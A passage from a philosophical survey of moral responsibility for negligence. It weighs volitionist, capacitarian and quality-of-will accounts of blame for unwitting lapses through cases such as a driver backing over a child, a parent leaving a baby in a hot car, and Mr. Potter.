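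Dormant beliefs are still a better basis for blaming Tara than for blaming the babysitter. Tara knows that she is drinking her third gin, and she could recall at any moment why she shouldn't. The babysitter has a dormant belief about the baby's allergy, but it did not come to mind when she fed the baby, so it is hard to say that she acted in spite of it. Nate's case is even harder. He has a standing belief that drivers ought to look behind them, but he has no belief, dormant or otherwise, that there is a child behind this car.

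Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless look instead at what the person knew before she forgot. They hold that someone can be to blame for an unwitting wrong if she knew she was doing something that risked her forgetting, even if she never judged that taking the risk was wrong. Suppose the babysitter hears about the allergy, realises that she may well forget it, and doesn't write it down. According to the regress argument, she is to blame only if she also believed that not writing it down was wrong, but on Nelkin and Rickless's account her awareness of the risk can be enough. Alexander Guerrero makes a related proposal about moral uncertainty. He holds that a person who suspects an act may be wrong and does it anyway can be to blame even if she isn't sure that it is.

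This is the most useful of these replies for cases of forgetting, because people know a good deal about when they tend to forget. It also keeps blame dependent on something the person noticed, so a volitionist could accept it without giving up much. But it makes the babysitter's fault something like minor recklessness that came before the negligence. Nelkin and Rickless have no earlier awareness to appeal to when nothing warned the person that she might lose track.

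### Whether the ignorance must come from a knowing fault

James Montmarquet denies premise 2, that we are not directly responsible for our beliefs. He argues that we directly control how carefully we form beliefs, and that this gives us direct, though incomplete, control over the beliefs themselves, just as a person whistling with care controls both the whistling and the care. Zimmerman replies that whistling is an action, while a belief is a state that may result from taking care. This is a good reply, but someone who formed a belief lazily may still be indirectly to blame for the belief if she can be directly to blame for the laziness. Whether she can be directly to blame for the laziness without knowing that it was wrong depends on premise 3.

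William FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, argues against that premise using the case of Mr. Potter, the rich businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter thinks that his ruthless treatment of the poor families of Bedford Falls is acceptable business practice. He has lived for years among people who disagree, and he dismisses them without listening. He has never thought, "I ought to examine my views, but I won't," so he was never knowingly at fault, and the regress argument implies that he is excused.

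FitzPatrick asks what Potter could reasonably have been expected to do to avoid or correct his ignorance. He could have listened, since nothing in his abilities or surroundings made this unreasonably hard. He didn't listen because he was arrogant, complacent and self-indulgent. More generally, FitzPatrick holds that a person's ignorance is culpable if, given her capabilities and social opportunities, she could reasonably have been expected to take steps that would have prevented or corrected it, and she failed to take them either through akrasia or through the culpable exercise of vices such as laziness, dogmatism, incuriosity or contempt. On this view, Potter is directly to blame for refusing to listen, although he didn't see that it was wrong, and only derivatively to blame for the ruthless business decisions that followed.

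Levy replied in 2009 that we cannot reasonably expect Potter to listen to his critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that it is reasonable to expect a person to do something only if she could do it rationally, and that what she can do rationally depends on the reasons she thinks she has. Potter thinks his critics are naive and not worth hearing. His dismissiveness is a vice, but he does not see it as one, so he sees no reason to listen to them. If he did start listening, it would be by luck.

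FitzPatrick's article already contains part of a reply. Potter would never rely on a single group of analysts with a vested interest when judging the stock market, so he understands why one-sided information is unreliable, but he has never applied the point to his moral views. FitzPatrick concedes that if Potter had no grasp of why beliefs need testing, we would have to look further into his past, as Rosen says. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line. Levy is right that we cannot expect someone to act on a reason that nothing in her thinking could lead her to, but Potter could easily recognise his reason by applying a principle he already holds. Levy could insist that Potter still cannot make a connection he has never made. But then almost any failure to apply a principle one holds would be an excuse, including many that the person could have put right with a moment's thought.

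The vices FitzPatrick describes would also support blaming some careless people, such as a driver who is too lazy to find out what the warning light on his dashboard means. They would not support blame for every lapse. In an example of Rosen's that FitzPatrick discusses, a doctor orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type because it doesn't occur to her to double-check the chart. FitzPatrick agrees with Rosen that she may not be morally responsible for the harm if she has never made such a mistake before and doctors are normally entitled to rely on their memory for this. He would blame a doctor who knew she was forgetful and was too embarrassed to ask colleagues to check her orders, but that doctor was aware of the risk. FitzPatrick and the volitionists largely agree about one-off lapses by conscientious people.

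### Why tracing fails for pure negligence

The regress argument leaves tracing as the only way to justify blame for negligence. Sometimes tracing is easy. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Kevin Timpe gives the example of a student who cannot answer the questions on a test because, the night before, he considered studying but went to a party instead. His ignorance traces back to that decision, whose results were obvious at the time.

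Nate's inattention doesn't trace back to any such decision. King adds that even if Nate had chosen to turn his thoughts to the day's meetings, we would still have to show that this choice made him careless the way drinking makes a person drunk. People usually think about their plans for the day without hitting anyone. King also objects that Zimmerman's earlier article, from 1986, avoids the difficulty by covering only people who had previously considered the possibility of harm. Tracing works for them, but King thinks they are a minority of negligent people.

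Manuel Vargas found a further problem, which Timpe discusses at length. A person may freely do something that leads to a later wrong he could not have foreseen. For example, at fifteen, Jeff decides that girls like boys who behave like jerks, and he sets out to become one. It works so well that he stays that way, and in middle age he lays off a group of long-serving employees rudely and insensitively. He sees nothing wrong with his manner at the time. Most of us blame Jeff, even though no fifteen-year-old choosing to become a jerk could reasonably have foreseen that he would one day be dismissing people in the Midwest.

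Much carelessness also comes from habits people picked up long ago. A driver may glance only briefly at his mirrors because he learned on empty country roads, where it did no harm. Whether tracing lets us blame such people depends on how specific their foresight had to be. Zimmerman requires the person to have had in mind the kind of harm that occurred, while others require only that she foresaw that somebody might get hurt. The more general requirement lets us blame more people, and Timpe thinks that a better account of what responsible people must know makes the problem much smaller than Vargas claims. But changing the foresight requirement doesn't help with King's version of the case in which a wide-awake Nate looks up at a bird, because he had no earlier decision or bad habit to trace back to.

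Philosophers also disagree about how much blame tracing can transfer. Holly Smith distinguishes three positions on a person whose ignorance is her own fault. The ignorance is no excuse on the Conservative position, a partial excuse on the Moderate position, and a full excuse on the Liberal position. If the Liberal position were right and John had knowingly thrown the booklet away, he would be to blame for that but not for starting the treadmill. The regress argument assumes that blame does carry forward, so it departs less from ordinary practice than it would on the Liberal position.

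### Negligence and plain inadvertence

King reaches the volitionists' verdict on Nate more directly, by comparing him with Lenny, who trod on a friend's hand while watching a film. An obvious objection is that driving calls for more care than stepping over people in a living room, so Nate broke a stricter duty. King answers that saying driving calls for more care just means that it is more dangerous. We license drivers because careless driving does so much damage, and the licence certifies that they can take the same care everyone owes in everything they do.

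King also seems right that if Lenny is not responsible, the danger of driving cannot by itself make Nate responsible. As King allows, a worse harm can make a responsible person more blameworthy, but it is hard to see how it could make someone responsible who would otherwise be excused.

So either Nate and Lenny are both to blame or neither is, and someone who blames them both must meet King's demand for one explanation of careless and deliberate wrongs. She may be able to meet it by saying that Nate, Lenny and a man who stabs someone all fell short of what they should and could have done. Knowing that one is doing wrong would then make a fault worse, but a person could be at fault without it. This is roughly what defenders of the Capacity view say, so King's demand gives no reason to prefer the awareness view to theirs.

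### The criminal-law version

The same dispute matters in criminal law, where a court may send a careless person to prison. Alexander and Ferzan, who objected to Westen's jury test, argue that "culpability entails control" and that a negligent person lacks the necessary control over the risk she creates. In their best-known case, self-absorbed parents are giving a dinner party and are keen to impress their guests. While mingling with them, the parents forget that they have left their small child in a running bath, and the child drowns.

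Alexander and Ferzan accept that the parents showed too little concern for the child, which on the Quality-of-will view would normally be enough to blame them. They deny that the parents are culpable, because on their account culpability requires a conscious state of mind at the time, and parents who have forgotten about the bath are not deciding to run a risk with it. The case is hard for the Awareness view because the parents forgot out of selfishness. Alexander and Ferzan's verdict would be easier to accept if the parents had forgotten the bath because another child had started choking.

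Much depends on what the parents were thinking when they left the bathroom. If it occurred to them that a running bath was dangerous and they went down to the guests anyway, they were reckless, and we can trace the death to that recklessness. If they thought, "We mustn't get caught up talking," and then did, Nelkin and Rickless could blame them because they had noticed the risk of forgetting. We need Alexander and Ferzan's verdict only for parents who meant to go back in a minute and noticed no risk in leaving. Many people will find it hard to believe that a parent could leave a small child in running water without noticing any risk, and this may be part of why we are so ready to blame them.

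Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd, in *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011), ask what there is to blame in an omission that nobody chose. In their view, a person who aims at an evil, or knowingly tolerates one, puts flawless practical reasoning to bad use, whereas a negligent person's reasoning has failed. The cause may be clumsiness, stupidity, weakness or selfishness, and these have so little in common that Moore and Hurd think of negligence as a catch-all for conduct that does not meet the requirements of the higher kinds of fault. We may think less of someone for being selfish, but they do not think this judgment of her character justifies the judgment the criminal law requires, that she did something culpable.

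Moore and Hurd's contrast fits awkwardly with the regress argument. According to Rosen, the only people directly to blame are those who act against their own judgment about what they should do. Such a person's reason is not working smoothly, and she is not in full control of herself. If lack of control excuses Nate, it is unclear why it doesn't also excuse the man who has a last drink before driving home while telling himself that he mustn't. Volitionists can reply that he was at least aware of the reason not to drink and could have acted on it. But this makes awareness matter rather than control, and they then need to explain why awareness is so important.

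Andrew Simester objects to the sceptics' idea of control. In his view, people control what they do by acting voluntarily, whether or not they consciously deliberate. An experienced driver changes gear, keeps her distance and slows for a bend while thinking about something else, and we would still say that she controls the car. If she can control the car without conscious attention when she drives well, it is not clear why she must be paying conscious attention to be responsible for driving badly. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that she controls the gear change because she means to change gear, whereas Nate did not mean to hit the child. This is true, but it only repeats that negligent harm is unintended, which everyone already accepts.

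### What the view costs

Zimmerman calls his own view "pretty radical", according to a book review on Philosophy News. He thinks few wrongs done in ignorance result from an earlier wrong done knowingly, and Timpe quotes him as saying that we would have to "cut back fairly drastically" on blaming people for their ignorance. Levy agrees that people seldom skip a precaution while thinking it wrong to skip it, and cites psychological research in support.

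Rosen claims that we can hardly ever tell whether akrasia has occurred, not that it is rare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that akrasia is easy to confuse with a more ordinary kind of weakness, in which someone at first thinks she shouldn't do something, loses confidence when the time comes, and persuades herself that it is fine. She is then no longer acting against her judgment, so on Rosen's view she may have an excuse. Since we usually cannot tell the two apart, even in our own case, he recommends that we suspend judgment about blame altogether.

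FitzPatrick considers this the weakest step in Rosen's argument, and he seems right. People sometimes feel guilty while they are doing something, which is good evidence that they haven't persuaded themselves it is fine. Sometimes they also hide what they are doing, or admit afterwards that they knew better. None of this is conclusive, but we don't require certainty about other psychological facts. FitzPatrick mentions people who know they should check their car's brakes or the radon level in their house but keep putting it off because they have other bills to pay. If the brakes fail, we can often be fairly confident that the owner knew they needed checking.

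So the Awareness view still allows us to blame the owner of the car with bad brakes, the doctor who hid her forgetfulness, and Sven, who kept drinking before he drove home. It excuses Nate, and Ann, who missed a stop sign while thinking about a problem at work. It also excuses some people whose conduct seems much worse. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of the German policemen of Battalion 101, who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. On this view, if they did not know they were doing wrong, they are to blame only if they are to blame for not knowing.

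Someone excused in this sense can still have reason to be troubled by the harm he caused. Rosen describes a driver who injures a pedestrian through no fault of his own. The driver may rightly feel miserable that he was the one who caused the injury, a feeling Bernard Williams called agent regret. But he should not feel guilty, and Rosen holds that his victim is morally obliged to forgive him. If Nate is equally blameless, the child's parents must give up their resentment as soon as they understand what happened. Many parents would find this outrageous, though Levy thinks people's readiness to blame the careless is a poor guide to whether the careless deserve blame.

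This need not trouble a volitionist, whose argument was meant to show that ordinary blame is often mistaken. A critic has to say which premise is false. For pure negligence it has to be premise 1, that a person who does not know she is doing wrong is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing. The other replies do not defeat Nate's excuse, because he had no dormant belief about the child, noticed no risk of distraction and displayed no vice. Anyone who wants to blame him must hold that a person can be directly to blame for a lapse she was unaware of, and must explain what makes her blameworthy.

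## The view that people who care can still be to blame for a lapse

Defenders of the Capacity view, or capacitarians, answer that Nate is to blame because he should and could have noticed the child. Their main evidence is cases in which people with nothing wrong in their attitudes do serious harm through a lapse.

### Lapses by people who care

George Sher's Hot Dog case, which appears in Greenberg's *‘But What Does that Say About Me?’*, concerns a mother who leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She has often done this before and come back within minutes. This time the children are in trouble, the school has handled it badly, and she spends hours sorting it out. Busy looking after her children, she forgets the dog, which passes out from the heat. Nothing in the story suggests that she cares too little about the dog.

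Clarke uses a similar case, Hot Car, which he takes from Gary Watson. A father intends to drop his baby at a child-care centre on his way to work. She has just started there, and he has never taken her on this drive before. She sleeps in the back while he thinks about his lecture, as he does every morning. Out of habit, he drives straight to campus and leaves her in the parked car on a scorching day. Children die this way every year, and Clarke notes that their parents are usually loving and otherwise attentive.

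Ann, who missed a stop sign while thinking about a problem at work, belongs in the same group. She was watching the road, but not closely enough to see a sign she didn't expect. Clarke describes her failure as executive rather than motivational, meaning that she wanted to do the right things but failed to do them.

Bridge Collapse, a case from the philosopher Alisabeth Ayars, involves a failure of judgment. Marie, an experienced engineer, has to decide whether to close a bridge while her team loads it with weights to see how it responds. Closing a bridge is expensive, but she always does it when she thinks a test is too risky, and she usually judges the risk correctly. This time she fails to conclude that the test is too risky, even though the evidence of danger is extremely clear. She leaves the bridge open, it collapses, and a pedestrian dies. Clarke stipulates that Marie has good motives,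 is under no special pressure, and is not arrogant, lazy or overconfident. She therefore lacks the kind of vices for which FitzPatrick blamed Mr. Potter.

Clarke thinks all these people are to blame. He says that if the pedestrian's family forgave Marie, they would not be mistakenly forgiving someone blameless. Parents who leave a child in a hot car usually feel terrible guilt, and Watson, who opposes punishing them, doesn't think their guilt has to be a mistake. Experiments suggest that many people agree with Clarke, but Greenberg thinks the mother in Hot Dog made the kind of slip that any conscientious person might make on an off day, and that blame is out of place. Since intuitions differ, capacitarians need to explain why a lapse by someone who cares should count against her.

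### Should have noticed, could have noticed

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a workman who throws slates off a roof into a busy street without checking whether anyone is below. Clarke, in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, supposes that it never occurred to the man that he might hurt somebody, and that the slates injure a passer-by. The workman ought to have looked, because looking is an action and it was the only way to make sure that he didn't hit anyone. He was also able to look. He only had to turn his head to see the passer-by, and then he could have waited.

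Remembering is a harder case, because Clarke thinks that it isn't an action and that nobody can be obliged to do it. In his example, his wife phones as he leaves the office to say they are out of milk, and he promises to buy some. On the way home he starts thinking about a paper he is writing and drives past the shop. He was not at fault earlier in the evening, since setting an alarm for such a short drive would have been almost compulsive, and he often thinks about work in the car without forgetting anything. But he nearly always remembers plans like this, and nothing unusual, such as a gruesome accident by the road, made him forget this one. Clarke concludes that his forgetting fell below a standard that applied to him.

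This standard is less demanding than an ideal. Ideally, a man with a failing memory would remember the milk too, but he would not fall below his standard by forgetting it. The Model Penal Code compares a defendant with a reasonable person, and Amaya objects that someone who falls short of that person merely because he is bad at estimating risks doesn't seem to deserve moral blame. Clarke avoids the objection by comparing each person with what she herself can do in her situation.

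Capacitarians also have to show that the person could have remembered. Greenberg quotes Hart's condition that people we punish should have had "the normal capacities, physical and mental" to do what the law requires, and a fair opportunity to use them. The mental capacities include thinking before acting, remembering, and telling a dangerous situation from a harmless one. A defective memory, or repeated instruction and punishment that made no difference, can be evidence that a man lacked them. Without such evidence, Hart thinks, we can sometimes be as confident that a careless man could have thought about what he was doing as we are that a deliberate wrongdoer could have done otherwise.

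Clarke argues that a man who forgot to stop for milk could have bought it, because he could have recalled his plan, even though he couldn't have bought it on purpose while remaining unaware of the plan. In the same way, a woman who is sitting down is able to walk, though she can't walk while she stays seated.

Clarke thinks a morally responsible person is to blame for an omission she is unaware of if she was free in omitting the act and her unawareness fell below a cognitive standard that applies to her, given her abilities and situation. This lets him reject the first premise of the volitionists' regress argument, that someone who acts wrongly in ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance. He supports this with a variation on Hot Dog. Bob collects his daughter from school at a quarter to three and parks where the buses need to pass after three. The pickup never takes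 more than a couple of minutes, but today an administrator keeps him for half an hour, and he loses track of the car and blocks the buses. Setting a timer every day would have been obsessive, so Bob may not be to blame for losing track of the car, but Clarke thinks he is still to blame for not moving it.

Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *A Capacitarian Account of Culpability for Negligence*, finds it implausible that a blameless omission could make someone culpable for negligence. In his example, Jim forgets his car's annual check and drives for weeks with poor brakes. Rudy-Hiller holds that Jim is directly to blame for failing to take the car in, although he didn't realise he was failing to do so, and that his blame for driving with bad brakes derives from this. Rudy-Hiller therefore still relies on tracing, which Murray, in *The Place of the Trace*, argues any adequate control-based theory needs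 for certain kinds of negligence. But Rudy-Hiller traces Jim's driving back to an earlier lapse rather than a knowing fault, so the regress stops at a point where Jim was not aware of doing anything wrong.

### Why the lapse counts against her

This shows only that people sometimes perform below their abilities. Joseph Raz offers a reason to hold them responsible when they do. Each of us has what he calls a "domain of secure competence", a range of things we can do without first working out our chances of success. For most adults it includes walking downstairs, remembering an errand and driving to work. He thinks our sense of who we are depends partly on this competence, so disowning what we do within it would be "false to who we are". He holds that we are responsible for conduct that results from our powers of rational agency, whether they work well or badly, unless something such as sleep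 or a drug has suspended them.

Rudy-Hiller, drawing on Raz and on Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, adds that careless people themselves have an interest in being held to account. If Jim rejects all blame because he simply forgot, others can fairly take him to be saying that he can't be trusted to remember such things. By accepting blame, he keeps his standing as a competent adult. Rudy-Hiller admits that this argument is pragmatic. It doesn't prove that Jim deserves blame, since a person might want others to treat him as responsible when he isn't.

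Sher's account in *Who Knew?* (2009) depends less on competence. He agrees that the person's ignorance must fall below a standard that applies to her, and adds that it must come from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make her who she is. On his account, she is responsible because the lapse originates in her, not because she had control over it. The mother in Hot Dog may have forgotten the dog because it is in her character to throw herself into her children's troubles. This explains why the lapse is hers, but it is harder to see why she is to blame for a lapse that comes from a trait most people would admire.

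Work on vigilance describes more precisely what goes wrong. In a case Amaya discusses, Randy promises to buy groceries for his wife's party and then drives straight home, absorbed in his thoughts. He may have forgotten because the party didn't matter to him. But if it did, Amaya suggests, his lapse may have been an error of vigilance, in which he divided his memory and attention badly among his goals of driving, thinking about work and stopping at the shop. Murray and Vargas treat vigilance as a form of control, since people use it to keep their plans on track while they are thinking about something else.

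If this is right, the father in Hot Car failed at something closer to carrying out a decision than to seeing well in the dark. Clarke similarly says that all four cases involve "a fault of will". Marie made a judgment that went against her own evidence, Ann didn't watch the road as closely as she herself wanted to, and the father didn't carry out his intention to drop off his daughter. Each of them failed in deliberating, deciding or carrying out a decision, although their desires, values and cares were as they should be. By the same reasoning, Clarke holds that a careful person who drops a vase is not morally to blame, because only her grip failed, and neither is a footballer who misses a kick.

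This partly provides the single explanation that King demanded for careless and deliberate wrongs. A man who stabs someone and a father who forgets his child both wrong another person through a fault of will, although the faults are very different. Lenny, who trod on a friend's hand while watching a film, could be slightly to blame in the same way, because he knew people were lying on the floor and could have looked down. But some people will say that a fault of will that involves no bad desire or value is just a malfunction.

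### Whether an unused ability can justify blame

Many critics doubt that we can establish that a person could have noticed something when she didn't. Greenberg, who refers to Moore and Hurd on this question, asks which facts we should hold fixed. If we hold fixed everything about Ann at the moment she reached the stop sign, including how absorbed she was in her work, it is hard to see how she could have noticed the sign. If we hold fixed only her eyesight and her skill as a driver, then she could have noticed it, but so could a driver who had just heard that her mother had died. We need a reason to hold some facts fixed and not others.

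Hart's comparison with deliberate wrongdoing is part of an answer. If we hold fixed everything about a thief, including how much he wanted the wallet, he could not have left it alone either, and few people conclude that no thief is ever to blame. Rudy-Hiller tries to say which facts matter. Jim has remembered the annual check before and routinely remembers tax day and his dentist's appointments, so we have good evidence of his abilities. He also had a fair opportunity to use them, because nothing in his situation, such as overwhelming grief, made remembering unusually hard. Rudy-Hiller thinks evidence about how often people fail in various circumstances can help us decide what counts as unusually hard, and that opportunity and blame both come in degrees.

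This test seems workable, and it separates Ann from the grieving driver. But Rudy-Hiller accepts that his idea of fair opportunity is partly moral, because it depends on what we may reasonably expect of people. We count Ann's absorption in her work against her partly because we expect drivers to manage their own thoughts. A sceptic can say that this assumes what the capacitarian set out to prove. Raz asks only whether Ann's lapse came from a malfunction of her rational powers, so he avoids the question of what she could have done at that moment. But he then has to distinguish malfunctioning powers from suspended ones, and Rudy-Hiller objects that, taken literally, Raz's principle would hold people responsible for forgetting caused by a stroke.

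Levy defends Mr. Potter by arguing that we can expect people to do only what they could do rationally. This argument would excuse many lapses too. Clarke replies that we aren't asking anyone to act while she sees no reason to. If she can come to see the reason and then act on it, she can rationally do what we demand. This reply is especially strong for Hot Car, because the father already believed that his daughter was in the car and intended to drop her off. He needed only to bring this to mind, without any new information or values.

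Many philosophers think that responsibility depends only on what actually happened, not on what the person could have done. They were persuaded by examples like those Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In one such example, a man decides for his own reasons to kill someone, while a bystander stands ready to force him to if he wavers but never has to act. The killer could not have avoided killing, but he still seems to be to blame because of what actually led him to do it. *Moral Responsibility and Negligence* (2025), in *Midwest Studies in Philosophy*, calls these philosophers' view the Actual Sequence Thesis and argues that negligence is a problem for it. The article assumes, in line with common sense, that people can be responsible for negligence, and concludes that the ability to do otherwise is at least sometimes what makes them responsible.

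Ann's case shows why someone might think so. She was thinking about her work as she drove, and she passed a sign without seeing it. Suppose another driver did the same, but had an undiagnosed vision defect that would have kept her from seeing the sign however hard she looked. Most people who blame Ann would excuse this driver, and the difference seems to be that Ann could have seen the sign. A defender of the Actual Sequence Thesis can reply that Ann's working eyesight is also part of what actually happened. But her eyesight matters only because it meant she could have seen the sign. By contrast, *Minding Negligence* (2022) revises the legal concept of negligence so that it refers to a mental state the person actually had rather than one she should have had. This revision is meant for sceptics who think that responsibility requires a mental state.

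### Whether noticing is within our control

Zimmerman argues that responsibility requires more control than careless people have. He imagines Sam, who walks past a department store without knowing that its next customer will win a big prize. Sam could easily have gone in, but his wife would be unfair to berate him for missing the prize. Zimmerman thinks this is because Sam didn't know about the opportunity, and he concludes that we are responsible only for what we know we can bring about.

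Clarke changes the story to show that a weaker principle would explain it. In the new version, Sam has read in that morning's paper that a mannequin in the window will raise its hand when the store is one customer short of a million. He walks past the waving mannequin without making the connection. Now his wife has some ground for complaint, although he is just as unaware of the prize as before. Clarke thinks the first Sam has an excuse because his ignorance, unlike the second Sam's, was not substandard.

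Alexander and Ferzan make the objection more directly, inviting the reader to "try thinking of what you are not thinking of, but should be!" Clarke replies that you can try by asking yourself whether you are forgetting something. This is a fair answer, although the father in Hot Car would have needed some reason to ask. Alexander and Ferzan also argue that nobody could obey an order to notice and remember everything that bears on the safety of others. Clarke can agree, since he blames people only for lapses that fall below what they can normally manage.

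The underlying disagreement is about whether a person must exercise control over what she does to be blameworthy, as volitionists think, or only have it, as Rudy-Hiller thinks. He compares a careless person with a goalkeeper who lets in an easy ball of a kind he has caught many times. The fans blame him, though not morally, because he had the ability and a good opportunity to catch it but failed to use them. Rudy-Hiller concedes that he has no decisive argument against someone who insists that unused control is not enough for blame.

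People can also increase the control they have. Williams (2020), in *Taking Responsibility for Negligence and Non-Negligence*, argues that gaining control over our own agency, and over a risky world, is a basic responsibility, which we bear partly as individuals and partly together. Amaya argues that an instruction to be careful can't guide someone while she has forgotten it, so if blame does any good, it probably does so by changing her habits. A father who has heard about hot-car deaths might start putting his work bag in the back seat beside the baby. This gives us a reason to keep blaming people for lapses, but it doesn't show that a father who left his baby in the car deserved blame.

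### Glitches and bad luck

Rosen argues that many negligent people are not to blame because their failures to notice are mere glitches. Ayars applies the same worry to forgetting, and would blame only people who fail to use a specifically rational capacity. On this narrower view, Marie may be to blame because she reasoned badly, but the father in Hot Car may not be, because memory is not a rational capacity.

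Clarke thinks this distinction doesn't help. The father's memory may not be a rational capacity, but failing to act on one's own plan is a failure of rationality. And if we can call his forgetting a glitch, we can say the same of Marie's misjudgment, since her judgment usually works well. Clarke answers the complaint that both were just unlucky by arguing that we take credit when our faculties work well, even by luck, so we can't disown them when they fail. Rudy-Hiller points out that it would be strange for someone to refuse praise for a witty remark because some mechanism inside him had produced it.

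Blame for failing at something easy doesn't have to come with praise for succeeding at it. We blame people for stabbing their neighbours, for example, without praising everyone who doesn't. So the fact that nobody gets moral praise for remembering that there is a baby in the car doesn't undermine the comparison with credit. The more serious difficulty is that wit shows something about the person, and it is not clear what a single slip of memory shows.

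Greenberg makes this his main objection. He takes it from Andrew Simester, who argues that having a capacity makes a person open to praise or blame but doesn't determine which she deserves. Greenberg's example is *State v. Williams* (1971), in which a court in Washington State convicted two Native American parents of manslaughter. They thought their baby had a toothache, but the tooth was infected, and he died. They feared, realistically at the time, that the authorities would take him away if they went to a doctor. They had recognised illness in him before and found him medical care, so they seem to have had the capacity to see the danger. Greenberg thinks they made an understandable mistake out of wishful thinking and were not culpable.

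He contrasts them with an invented couple, Sam and Tiffany, rich social climbers who never take in how ill their child is because they are busy planning a party. Greenberg thinks that Sam and Tiffany are culpable, and that capacity can't explain the difference. If the real parents' fear made it too hard for them to see the danger, extreme self-absorption might make it just as hard for Sam and Tiffany. He proposes that a person is culpable only if her lapse comes from her rational powers within her domain of secure competence and shows ill will or too little good will.

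Greenberg's comparison is strong evidence that indifference makes a lapse worse. It is weaker evidence that a lapse without indifference is blameless, since the parents in *State v. Williams* also faced a real threat that Ann and Marie did not, and a capacitarian can say that this threat reduced the parents' opportunity. Greenberg objects that the appeal to opportunity is empty unless the capacitarian can say independently when an opportunity is fair. Rudy-Hiller's test partly does this. The capacitarian can also question whether a lapse has to reflect badly on someone before we may blame them. It does if blame is a judgment about a person's values. But Clarke is concerned with accountability, and the passenger's family may be able to hold Ann accountable without thinking she is a bad person.

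### Between blame and excuse

Some philosophers look for a middle position. Björnsson allows that Marie may deserve "skill blame", the kind we direct at ourselves for failing to solve a puzzle, but not moral blame. Tannenbaum counts Ann's lapse as a "mere moral failure" and not a wrong, since no fault in her led to it. Clarke replies that Ann wronged the people she hurt, and so did wrong, because she didn't meet their claim on her not to be harmed in this way. She also didn't need better information to avoid the mistake, since she could have seen the sign. Clarke seems right, because whether Ann wronged the passenger should depend on how she drove and not also on how she felt about him.

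Elinor Mason thinks that people who do wrong inadvertently do not bear ordinary blame but can choose to take responsibility, which makes them blameworthy in what she calls an extended way. Most of her examples concern close relationships, where this view is attractive. A husband who forgets the milk can say, "That's my fault," even if he could have offered an excuse, and his wife may be glad that he didn't. But Mason thinks that taking responsibility is optional even there, and that someone who refuses it avoids the blame. On this view, the family's right to blame Ann would depend on her agreement. Clarke rejects this and holds that the people in his cases are to blame whether or not they accept responsibility.

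Herstein (2019), in *Nobody's Perfect*, accepts much of the capacitarian account but adds that everyone sometimes fails at things they can easily do. He compares two surgeons, Ed and Ned, who have the same training and skill. Ed almost always operates as well as he can, while Ned makes occasional slips. One day each leaves a clamp inside a patient. Herstein uses "quality of agency" to mean how reliably a person lives up to her own competence. Ed's is about as high as any human being's can be, so his mistake mostly reflects human fallibility. Ned's mistake reflects more of his own shortcomings, so he is more responsible for it. Herstein thinks the chief of surgery should console Ed rather than blame him.

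Suppose that the best possible surgeon slips once in a thousand operations and Ned slips twenty times in a thousand. About one in twenty of Ned's slips would have happened even if he had been as reliable as anyone can be, though nobody could say which ones. Herstein can treat responsibility as a matter of degree and hold Ned largely responsible for each slip. But then Ned's responsibility for this clamp depends on how he does in other operations, and a patient may feel that her complaint should concern only her own operation.

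Herstein accepts that Ed violated his patient's rights but denies that Ed is responsible. If this position is coherent, Clarke's argument from the victims' claims shows that Ann did wrong but not that she is to blame. Herstein's view also comes close to excusing many of the people capacitarians most want to blame, since a parent who forgets her child once after years of faultless care resembles Ed much more than Ned. Nate might be like either surgeon. If he has backed out safely on thousands of mornings, Herstein would hold him much less responsible than a driver who often nearly hits someone, even if both looked away for the same two seconds.

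## When a lapse is evidence of how much someone cares

Nate's driving record matters to Herstein. On the Quality-of-will view, it matters for a different reason, as evidence of how much weight Nate gives to other people's safety. In his 2009 article, King argues that a single careless act is too little evidence of this, and that the view therefore can't explain why people like Nate are to blame.

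### Lapses as evidence and lapses as effects

Defenders of the view usually claim that blameworthy conduct "manifests" a poor quality of will. King complains that they seldom explain what this means. It could mean that the conduct is evidence of the attitude or that the attitude causes it. Both are plausible when a man punches a bartender, but King thinks neither is true of careless people in general.

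On the evidential reading, Nate's failure to look shows that he cares too little about the people he might hit. King accepts that any act is some evidence of a person's attitudes, but he thinks we need something like a pattern before drawing that conclusion. He points out that the usual examples contain words like "routinely" and "repeatedly". Nate lapsed once, and he could have been an exemplary driver until then. He would still have been negligent that morning, because one failure to take care is enough.

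On the causal reading, Nate failed to look because he cares too little. King doubts that Nate's attitudes to other people played any part, since he didn't know anyone was there and wasn't even thinking about backing up. King then supposes that the child is a neighbour's son who mows Nate's grass and shovels his sidewalk, and that Nate is grateful to him and thinks him a fine young man. It would be hard to claim that ill will towards the boy caused the lapse. So someone who cares can still have a lapse, and in that case the Quality-of-will view gives no grounds for blaming him.

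King contrasts Nate with an inconsiderate husband, a case he develops from an example of Angela Smith's. The husband hardly considers his wife's interests, preferences or values when he makes plans and choices, though he doesn't set out to thwart her. If he valued her properly, he would not keep leaving her out, so we can infer that he lacks concern for her, and this lack plausibly explains each new failure. King allows that the Quality-of-will view looks promising here, and that Nate would be in the same position if he had made a habit of backing out without looking.

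King's objection to the evidential reading is stronger than his objection to the causal one. Nate can be grateful to one boy and still give too little weight to the safety of whoever may be behind his car, for instance by thinking that only nervous drivers need to check their mirrors. He wasn't thinking about backing up, but too little concern for others might be the reason he wasn't. King explains that he is concerned with what we can reasonably infer from an action, not with the causal connections themselves. His argument shows that we are seldom entitled to conclude from one lapse that someone cares too little, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

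### Whether the inattention is itself a lack of regard

A defender of the Quality-of-will view might try to avoid the problem of inference by saying that failing to consider the people behind you is itself poor regard, so Nate's inattention doesn't have to be a sign or an effect of it. King calls this reply attractive but rejects it for two reasons.

King thinks this reply settles the matter by fiat. We do not conclude that a friend bears us ill will because he forgot our birthday once, partly because we have so much evidence of his good will. If a single failure to consider someone were enough to count as ill will, that evidence would be irrelevant. King also objects that the reply gives up on explaining all blame in the same way. The man who punches the bartender has an active ill will that helps to explain the punch, but Nate's supposed ill will cannot explain his inattention, because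 it is that inattention.

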